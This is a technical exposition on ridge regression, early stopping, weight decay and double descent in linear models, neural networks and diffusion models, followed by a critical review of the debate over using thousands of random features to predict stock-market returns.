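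Ridge can do much worse than early stopping when the responses are noisy and the k-th largest feature variance falls like k^(−a). An exponent r measures how strongly the signal concentrates in the high-variance directions. For r up to 1, both methods reach the best possible worst-case rate for n examples, n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)). For larger r, early stopping still reaches that rate, but on some problems the ridge risk falls no faster than n^(−2a/(1+2a)), whatever the non-negative penalty. With a = r = 2, the rates are n^(−8/9) for early stopping and n^(−4/5) for ridge, so at a million examples the ridge risk would be about 3.4 times as high, ignoring constants.

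Ridge stops improving because it shrinks even the strongest directions noticeably. It removes a fraction of about λ from a coefficient along a direction of variance 1, so its squared bias is of order λ² even if all the signal lies in that direction. About λ^(−1/a) directions have variance above λ, and each adds about 1/n to the variance of the fit. Squared bias and variance balance at order n^(−2a/(1+2a)), and concentrating the signal further doesn't improve this rate. Early stopping at time t removes only a fraction exp(−t) from the strong coefficient, so its bias comes almost entirely from weak directions, which contain little of the signal in these problems.

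Stark and Steinberger also studied gradient descent with a ridge penalty in the objective. If the penalty is at least λ* = γ/SNR and the steps are small enough, the risk falls at every step, and with λ* itself it approaches that of tuned ridge. The risk no longer follows a U-shaped curve over training time, so the only reason to stop early is to save computation. They acknowledge that this can fail if the true coefficients lie along the leading direction of the training inputs, the kind of alignment that favours early stopping in the other paper.

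Their motive is partly to save computation. One step of gradient descent takes on the order of np operations, so a few hundred steps can take much less computation than an exact solution when n and p are both large. To set the penalty, they estimate σ² and r² from ‖y‖², ‖Xᵀy‖² and the sample covariance matrix, which takes about as much computation as one ridge fit. They count leave-one-out cross-validation as a separate fit for every candidate penalty, but one eigendecomposition can be reused for all of them, so the saving is smaller than they suggest.

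### Where early stopping falls short

Early stopping cannot undo the shrinkage caused by weak features. Wu and colleagues prove that the risk of gradient descent is at least a constant times the squared bias of the minimum-norm interpolator. In their example, one useful direction has variance n^(−0.9), and at least n² useless directions have a total variance of about 1. The useless directions act as an implicit penalty of about 1/n, which removes a fraction n^(−0.1) of the useful coefficient. The risk is therefore at least of order n^(−0.2) at any stopping time, even without noise.

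On the same problem, stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once has a risk of order (ln n)/n. This is probably because each update uses an example the model has not yet fitted, so the useless features absorb little of its response. But stochastic gradient descent does worse than full gradient descent on other problems, and Wu and colleagues show that neither method is better in general.

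Their comparison with ridge covers only non-negative penalties. They conjecture that gradient descent would also do as well as ridge with negative penalties if it took larger steps. When ηdⱼ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots, and after an odd number of steps k the fraction 1 − (1 − ηdⱼ)^k is greater than 1, as it is under a negative penalty.

In practice an analyst tries only a limited number of settings. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2022), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, compare the first k iterates of gradient descent with k evenly spaced ridge penalties. They assume coefficients with no preferred direction, so tuned ridge is again the benchmark, and they measure how far the best fit in each set falls short of it. When the sample variances fall like i^(−α) with α < 1 and the signal is strong, the shortfall of gradient descent can be arbitrarily many times smaller than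 that of ridge. The reverse can happen when α > 1.

These ratios make the difference look larger than it is, because both shortfalls may be tiny compared with the total error. An evenly spaced grid also suits ridge poorly when the best penalty is close to zero. A logarithmic grid, recommended in the previous section for other reasons, would probably remove much of the disadvantage.

### Weight decay and width

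The easiest network to compare with ridge regression has two layers, with fixed random weights in the first. Training the second layer with squared error and weight decay is ridge regression on random features. In the Fashion-MNIST experiments described earlier, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the best penalty removes the peak in this model's test error, whether they varied the number of features or the number of training images.

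They then trained whole networks on CIFAR-100. Each network had five layers, four of them convolutional with k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, and they varied k. Each trained for a million steps of stochastic gradient descent on randomly flipped and cropped images. They added no noise to the labels, and earlier work had shown that this family of networks has a double-descent curve even without it.

With too little weight decay or none, test error again rose and then fell a second time as the networks grew. With the best weight decay at each width, the error fell almost steadily. Nakkiran and colleagues call the tuned curve "largely monotonic", a weaker claim than the one they proved for linear models. No single weight decay was best at all widths.

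This is expected from linear theory, since the best penalty in the projection example also changed with model size. In a network, the best weight decay has a further reason to change with width, because the same setting has different effects at different widths.

*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) analyses two-layer ReLU networks whose output scale depends on their width. Some combinations of width, scale and weight decay make it optimal to set every weight to zero, so the network learns nothing. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent collapsed as predicted, but those trained with Adam or AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight, did not. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, which is not equivalent to adding a ridge penalty to the training error when step sizes are adaptive. Results about ridge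 penalties may therefore not transfer directly to networks trained with AdamW.

### When trained networks show a peak

Many networks show no peak in test error even without tuning. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) looked for double descent in networks trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, but test accuracy never dropped near the interpolation threshold. Accuracy was 89.7% with 8 hidden units, 93.4% with 16 and 95.4% with 32, the smallest network that classified every training image correctly. It reached 96.7% with 128 units and stayed within 0.2 points of that up to 1,024. The digits have few wrong labels, and the peak is also small in linear models when there is little noise to amplify.

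Label noise makes the peak much easier to find. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks with between 17 and 4,097 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and replaced some of the answers with random wrong ones. Test error rose near the size at which the network could fit all the wrong answers, then fell again. This happened with three optimisers and several activation functions.

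Stronger weight decay moved this threshold to larger widths. In ordinary ridge regression, by contrast, a penalty lowers the peak but generally leaves it near p = n. Liu and Lu suggest that weight decay restricts the functions a network can represent, so the network needs more units to memorise the same noise. Past the threshold, larger ReLU networks did at least as well as smaller ones, whereas accuracy levelled off with two other activation functions. These results describe the second descent at a fixed weight decay, so they don't show how much larger networks gain when weight decay is tuned at each width.

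Liu and Lu forced the network to treat both numbers identically, so that it had to give the same answer for a + b and b + a even if the noisy labels differed. The network then could not fit the noise at any width. Accuracy did not vary steadily with width, so adding units was no longer a reliable remedy. They suggest that choosing the weight decay well may help more.

Liu and Lu also question the common explanation that early stopping works because networks learn the correct labels before the wrong ones. In their experiments, where every step used the full training set, accuracy on the wrong labels rose first. They saw the same early pattern in a three-layer network trained on MNIST. Early stopping may still help in such cases, but not because the network has yet to learn the noise.

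*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) splits the test error into two parts and locates the peak in one of them. It describes ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 16 widths, the largest 32 times the smallest, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels replaced at random. A separate decoder predicted the class from each network's internal representation. The decoder's error fell steadily with width, while its disagreement with the network's output peaked near the interpolation threshold.

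So the representations kept improving while the final step from representation to label became unstable. This supports the linear account of the peak, because the last layer of a network is a linear model fitted to learned features. One of the decoder's settings was chosen to minimise its error on the test images, so that part of the error looks slightly too small.

The shape of the curve also depends on the learning rate and training time. In an experiment with one-hidden-layer networks on 784-pixel images, *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) found a second rise in test error at large widths, which it calls "double ascent". Retraining with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 epochs gave low errors and brought back the second descent. A rise in error with width can be a sign of insufficient training, so comparing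 sizes requires tuning the training procedure as well as the penalty.

### Diffusion models need the penalty

Diffusion models, a type of image generator, are the clearest case in which large networks help only when they are regularised. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from training images, which is a regression problem. The training set contains n images, each with m different noise patterns. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 small photographs of faces. They trained for two million steps to approximate convergence.

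The test error peaked at a model size that grew with both n and m, and the paper's random-feature theory puts the peak near nm parameters. The error began to rise at a much smaller size, about n parameters. After the peak it fell, but only to a plateau above its earlier minimum. In normal training m is around 2,000, so the peak lies at very large sizes and real models are on the rising part of the curve.

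The plateau is high because of bias. The nm noisy images form n clusters, one around each training image. A model that fits them all learns to move any noisy input towards the nearest training image, so it reproduces the training set instead of producing new faces. More parameters and more noise patterns bring it closer to that solution. In ordinary regression, excess capacity can absorb noise harmlessly, but here the model uses it to memorise images.

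A ridge penalty in the theory and early stopping in the experiments removed both the peak and the plateau. The lowest test error, and the best image quality on a standard measure, then came from models with many more parameters than images. Regularised large models beat unregularised ones of every size. Large models were also best in the earlier experiments on image classification with kernels, but there almost exact interpolation was necessary for the lowest error, whereas in diffusion models it is harmful.

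### One penalty for all widths

If the best penalty changes with width, no single value is best at every width. In the projection example, with λ = 5, which is best at p = n, the test error falls from 5.93 at 0.5n features to 5.85 at n, 5.71 at 2n and 5.34 at 5n. There is no peak, but the largest model is worse than the minimum-norm interpolator, which has an error of 5.25. With λ = 1, which is best at 5n, the largest model's error is 5.19. However, the error at n features is 6.30, higher than the 6 from always predicting zero, so a low peak remains.

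Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, proves a similar result for networks of several layers. The penalty is a variant of the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. Yu derives one guarantee on the error for small networks and another for large ones, and each requires a different penalty. If the penalty meets these requirements as the width grows, the error falls, peaks at the interpolation threshold and falls again. The ratio of the peak error to the final error grows without limit as the sample grows.

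The rise occurs because the guarantee for small networks requires a larger and larger penalty as the width approaches the threshold, which pushes the fit further from the true function. Fitting noise plays no part, since the penalty is large enough at every width to keep the noise under control. Yu also proves that no single penalty for all widths can both satisfy the guarantee near the threshold and reach the low final error.

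A peak may still be avoidable. The lower bound on the error near the threshold holds only because the guarantee requires such a large penalty, and an analyst who tunes the penalty at each width can use a smaller one. Even a constant penalty might work well without meeting the conditions of the proof. Nakkiran and colleagues tuned the penalty at each width, so their nearly steady curves are compatible with Yu's theorem.

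Yu's mechanism applies to path-regularised networks, and Yu doesn't claim that it explains double descent in networks trained without a penalty. The lower bound on prediction error also holds only when the size of the true function relative to the noise is within a certain range. Yu suggests informally that weight decay would change only the smoothness of the double-descent curve, but the CIFAR-100 experiments are evidence against that.

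### What changes when the features are learned

With fixed features, a ridge penalty shrinks every direction and sets none exactly to zero. When a network learns its features, the same penalty on the weights can act very differently. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, analyse two-layer networks whose units square their inputs. The output for an input x is

Σ(wⱼᵀx)² = xᵀSx, with S = Σwⱼwⱼᵀ,

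where wⱼ holds the weights of unit j. The sum of squared weights equals the sum of the eigenvalues of S. Weight decay therefore penalises the eigenvalues themselves, whereas ridge regression on the fixed products of pairs of inputs would penalise their squares.

Suppose we estimate a single eigenvalue s by minimising (s − a)² plus a penalty, where a is the estimate without a penalty. With the ridge penalty s², the solution is a/2, so 3 becomes 1.5 and 0.4 becomes 0.2. With the penalty s, for s ≥ 0, the solution is a − 0.5, or zero if that is negative, so 3 becomes 2.5 and 0.4 becomes 0. Weight decay acts like the second penalty, so it keeps most of the strong component and removes the weak one. The trained network ends up with a few useful directions, and Erba and colleagues attribute its capacity control to them.

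Once the network has as many units as inputs, S can be any symmetric matrix with non-negative eigenvalues. Adding more units then changes neither the functions the network can represent nor the smallest penalty needed to represent each one. If training finds the best solution and the output has no width-dependent scaling, test error is therefore the same at all larger widths. In a ridge model, by contrast, adding random features keeps changing the fit.

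Some familiar patterns still hold. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studies how similar networks train over time. Test error was lowest at the smallest penalty tried when the responses were noiseless, but an intermediate penalty seemed best when they were noisy. Double descent appeared when the noise was strong and the penalty weak. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a peak in test error and a region of harmful overfitting. With a tuned penalty, the network avoids both and learns at the best possible rate. For noisy data, this rate matches the classical one for linear regression with approximately sparse coefficients, where ridge regression is generally not the best method.

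The networks trained on modular addition show how much fixed-feature theory can miss. Liu and Lu could recover the rule from the weights even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. Each unit's weights form a wave as a function of the input number, and keeping only the strongest frequency in each unit raised test accuracy to nearly 100%. The removed frequencies mainly stored the wrong answers, so test accuracy before filtering understated how well the network had learned the rule.

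Using the filter requires knowing that modular addition has a solution made of waves. Liu and Lu also tried dividing the units into one group for the rule and one for the noise, which doesn't require that knowledge. This improved accuracy less than the filter did, because most of the learned structure was spread across units that also stored noise.

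## Predicting stock returns with thousands of random features

Monthly stock-market returns are difficult to predict with regression, because very little of a return is predictable and nearly a century of data contains only about 1,100 months. In 2008 Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch concluded that the usual predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates, would not have helped investors time the market. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, turned the same predictors into thousands of random features, fitted them with ridge regression and reported large gains. They advise analysts to use the largest model they can compute. Critics reply that the forecasts are little more than averages of recent returns, and the debate was still going on in 2026.

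### Why a larger model should forecast better

Kelly and colleagues assume that the return depends linearly on D features. Their model uses p of these features and is trained on n months of data. They also assume that the true coefficients have no preferred direction, so each new feature is on average as useful as the old ones. If the features in the model are almost uncorrelated with those left out, and have a similar spread of variances at every model size, a larger model with a tuned penalty always forecasts better. For isotropic features, the best penalty is the same as in the earlier projection model, so this part of the theory closely matches the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues.

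Kelly and colleagues judge the forecasts by their accuracy and by what an investor would earn from them. They measure accuracy by the out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the test error divided by the average squared return. Always predicting zero gives an R² of zero, and forecasts with a larger test error give a negative R². To measure earnings, they imagine an investor who each month takes a position in the stock market equal to the forecast. They then calculate the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, multiplied by √12 to annualise it. Doubling every forecast leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged but can make the R² much worse.

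In their numerical example, D = 10n and the signal variance is a fifth of the noise variance. An investor who knew the true coefficients would have an R² of 16.7% and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.35. Their formulas imply that a tuned model's R² rises from only 0.03% at p = n to 0.27% at p = 10n, and its monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.017 to 0.052. The minimum-norm model at p = 10n has an R² of −7.6% but a Sharpe ratio of 0.050. Its forecasts are several times too large, which lowers its R² but doesn't affect its Sharpe ratio.

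Past the interpolation threshold, extra features don't raise the average return of the minimum-norm strategy. The features in the model contain a share p/D of the signal and the fit recovers a share n/p of that, so the product n/D does not depend on p. The strategy's Sharpe ratio rises with p only because volatility falls, and a penalty could also lower volatility. The tuned model instead improves because the added features give it access to more of the signal.

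### The experiment

The target was the monthly return on a broad index of US stocks from 1926 to 2020. The 15 inputs were 14 variables from Goyal and Welch's data and the previous month's return. Each pair of random Fourier features is the sine and cosine of 2ωᵀx, where x holds the inputs and ω is a vector of random normal weights. Kelly and colleagues used between 2 and 12,000 features and penalties from 0.001 to 1,000, on the scale used here. Each month they refitted the model to the previous 12, 60 or 120 months and forecast the next month's return. They repeated this with 1,000 draws of the random weights and averaged the performance figures. They included no intercept and divided returns by their volatility over the previous 12 months.

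With 12-month windows and almost no penalty, the strategy's average return rose until p = n and then stayed flat, as the theory predicts. Volatility peaked at p = n and then fell, so the Sharpe ratio dipped and recovered. The table compares the random-feature model with a linear regression on the 15 inputs. The information ratio is the Sharpe ratio of the part of the strategy's return that holding the market cannot explain.

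| Training months | Model | Monthly R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Linear, no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 12 | Linear, λ = 1,000 | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 | Random features, λ = 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 | Linear, no penalty | −96.6% | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 60 | Linear, λ = 1,000 | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 | Random features, λ = 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
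| 120 | Linear, no penalty | −26.6% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 120 | Linear, λ = 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 | Random features, λ = 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Most of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio comes from the penalty. With λ = 1,000, the 15-variable model has about the same Sharpe ratio as the model with thousands of features. The larger model still has a higher R² at every window length and a higher information ratio at 60 and 120 months. It also earns returns that the linear strategy does not, with an information ratio of 0.24 to 0.27 relative to that strategy (t-statistics of 2.2 to 2.5).

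The models in these comparisons were not tuned, because 1,000 was just the largest penalty in the grid. A large enough penalty brings any model's R² to about zero, so the linear model's R² of −3.8% means its penalty was still too small. Part of the large model's advantage in R² may therefore come from a penalty that happened to suit it better.

### Forecasts as averages of recent returns

Like any linear fit, a ridge forecast is a weighted sum of the training responses, here past returns. The weights depend only on the features, through the dot products between the features of different months. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, examined these weights for 12 months, 12,000 features and no penalty. With so many random Fourier features, the dot product between two months' features is close to a constant times

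exp(−2‖x − x′‖²),

where x and x′ are the 15 inputs in those months. A past return therefore gets a large weight if the inputs then were similar to the inputs now. Most of the inputs move slowly, so the most similar months are usually the latest ones. When the inputs are volatile, all past months look different from the present and the weights shrink. The result is a momentum strategy, which bets that recent gains will continue, with smaller bets in volatile times. (Kelly and colleagues also rescale the features within each window, which changes the kernel slightly. Nagel's adjusted version gave forecasts with a correlation of 0.93 with theirs.)

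Nagel then built such a strategy without regression. It averages the last 12 returns with weights that fall steadily from 12/78 to 1/78, and divides that average by the variance of the inputs. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the random-feature strategy. Once the benchmark included Nagel's strategy as well as the market, the unexplained return of the random-feature strategy fell by about two thirds and was no longer significant (t = 0.9).

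A regression with fixed weights can still learn. Given decades of data, a ridge regression can find similar months in history and average the returns that followed. Twelve months contain too few distinct situations for that. To demonstrate this, Nagel added artificial noise to the returns so that gains tended to reverse. The random-feature strategy continued to bet on momentum and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19. The added noise was about 10% a month, so large that no method could have learned the reversal from 12 observations. But the test shows that the strategy would have followed momentum whether or not it was profitable.

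Kelly and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reported that their strategy earned significantly more than an ordinary 12-month momentum strategy could explain, and that the least persistent inputs mattered most. For example, leaving out the previous month's market return lowered the R² by 1.9 percentage points. But their momentum benchmark did not adjust for the volatility of the inputs, which probably explains why it accounted for less of the strategy's return than Nagel's did. Removing fast-changing inputs would also alter the weights in Nagel's account, because those inputs contribute most to the distance between months.

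Two placebo tests gave opposite results. Nagel reports that Kelly and Malamud generated artificial inputs as persistent as the real ones but with constant volatility, and the strategy stopped working. Nagel instead randomly flipped the sign of each monthly shock to the inputs. This removes most of the information they could contain about returns but preserves their changes in volatility. The information ratio barely fell, from 0.26 to 0.23. The volatility of the inputs therefore seems to matter much more than their direction. Nagel's test cannot rule out that this volatility predicts returns, but the regression does not learn this from its 12 training returns.

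Nagel's calculation of how much a model could learn from 12 months of data supports the same conclusion. He assumed that the 12,000-feature model is exactly right and that the noise variance is five times the signal variance. Under these assumptions, the minimum-norm strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.02. Even with no noise, the ratio is only about 0.1, while the observed information ratios are near 0.3. Nagel also cites a 2025 paper by Fallahgoul that reaches a similar conclusion from information-theoretic bounds.

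Dividing returns by their recent volatility adds a smaller distortion. Even if the expected return is constant, the divided return is higher on average when volatility is low. Nagel estimates that this alone can produce an R² of about 0.43%, similar to the 0.3% to 0.6% in the table. The adjustment matters less for the trading strategy's earnings, since dropping it lowered the information ratio only from 0.30 to 0.26.

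### Averages, intercepts and the historical mean

Other criticisms concern how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. Nagel reports that Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could earn the published Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 separate strategies. When Daniel Buncic instead averaged the forecasts and evaluated the single resulting strategy, performance no longer rose with the number of features. Kelly and Malamud answered that averaging many small random models in effect produces a large one. They are right that an average of 1,000 models with two features each uses 2,000 features, but this also means that the benefit does not require fitting thousands of coefficients jointly.

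Buncic also added an intercept, and simple models then had higher Sharpe ratios. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), slides from Seoul National University, summarises the reply that leaving out the intercept stops the model from picking up the momentum effect. With a 12-month window, an intercept does add roughly the average of the last 12 returns.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) argue that the challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of features, from effective complexity, which accounts for shrinkage, and they also argue for combining many models.

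Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, argue that leaving out the intercept does not remove the average return from the forecasts. Kelly and colleagues did not centre their features, so many had non-zero means, and a feature that hardly changes within a training window acts almost like an intercept. When Guo and colleagues centred the features, the forecasting power disappeared. With an intercept, the forecasts followed the average return of the training window over a wide range of penalties. This agrees well with Nagel's account, because a 12-month average return is a momentum forecast.

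Guo and colleagues plotted test error against p/n, using up to 12,000 features and windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. The minimum-norm model showed double descent. Ridge regression with λ = 10⁹, which gives a practically constant forecast, had lower error at every model size, though the gap became negligible for very large models. The second descent is not evidence of a signal, because the isotropic formula predicts one even when r² = 0. The interpolator's risk is then σ²/(γ − 1), which falls towards zero as features are added. The best penalty, γσ²/r², is infinite in this case, and Guo and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model with an intercept.

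Their proof assumes that the features have no predictive power, so it cannot show that this holds in real markets. The evidence for that is empirical and includes a test in which models trained on the real predictors did not significantly outperform models trained on randomly resampled ones. Their benchmark is also weak for the shortest window. The average of 12 independent returns has variance σ²/12, so using it as a forecast raises the test error by about 8% of σ², far more than any gain in dispute. The model without an intercept shrinks this noisy average towards zero, which probably partly explains its slightly positive R².

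### What stock returns can test

Return data can be used to test whether a large model beats a constant forecast or a simple momentum rule, and whether scrambling the predictors makes its forecasts worse. On the evidence so far, the 12-month models fail these tests or pass them only narrowly. The data are much less useful for testing whether larger tuned models are better when the predictors do carry signal. If the signal in returns is close to zero, the best penalty is very large at every model size, so all tuned models give nearly the same forecast.

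In a discussion of the paper titled *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Lazarus (2022) pointed out that a negative R² could mean either that returns are unpredictable, or that they are predictable but depend on many variables or on relationships that change over time. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) tries to distinguish these two cases by using ridge regression on up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on the true predictability.

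Choosing a training window is difficult when the relationship between predictors and returns changes over time. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) explains that complex models can represent the true relationship better but need long training windows, over which that relationship may change. The theorem of Kelly and colleagues assumes a fixed relationship, so it does not show which effect is larger. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) studies changing relationships with the same 12-month protocol but only 600 features, on the grounds that the empirical gains from complexity vanish beyond p/n = 50.

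The short record limits every comparison. Over 90 years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√90, or 0.1, and detecting an information ratio of 0.1 at the usual significance level would take about 400 years. Kelly and colleagues found information ratios about half as large in 1975–2020 as in 1930–1974, and Nagel found that almost all the gains came before the 1970s. In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou report the same benefit from large models in international shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates. This broadens the evidence, but mechanical momentum could produce the same result if momentum was profitable in those markets.

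Studies of many individual stocks have much more data for each month. *Complexity for the Pricing Kernel* (2025) combines up to 360,000 portfolios, built from random features of company characteristics, to explain differences in average returns between stocks. With 360 months of training data, its largest model had pricing errors (the average returns left unexplained) 54.8% lower than those of a standard six-factor model. Nagel considers this model more likely than the market-timing strategy to be learning real patterns, partly because it did much better with 360 months than with 12, whereas the market-timing strategy did best with 12.

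Even there, performance depends on more than the number of features. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compared the minimum-norm fit with basis pursuit, the exact fit that minimises the sum of absolute coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. With 180 months of data and p/n extended from 1,000 to 2.4 million, basis pursuit overtook the minimum-norm fit in both Sharpe ratio and pricing error. Neither method uses a penalty, so we can't tell from this result how a tuned ridge model would compare.
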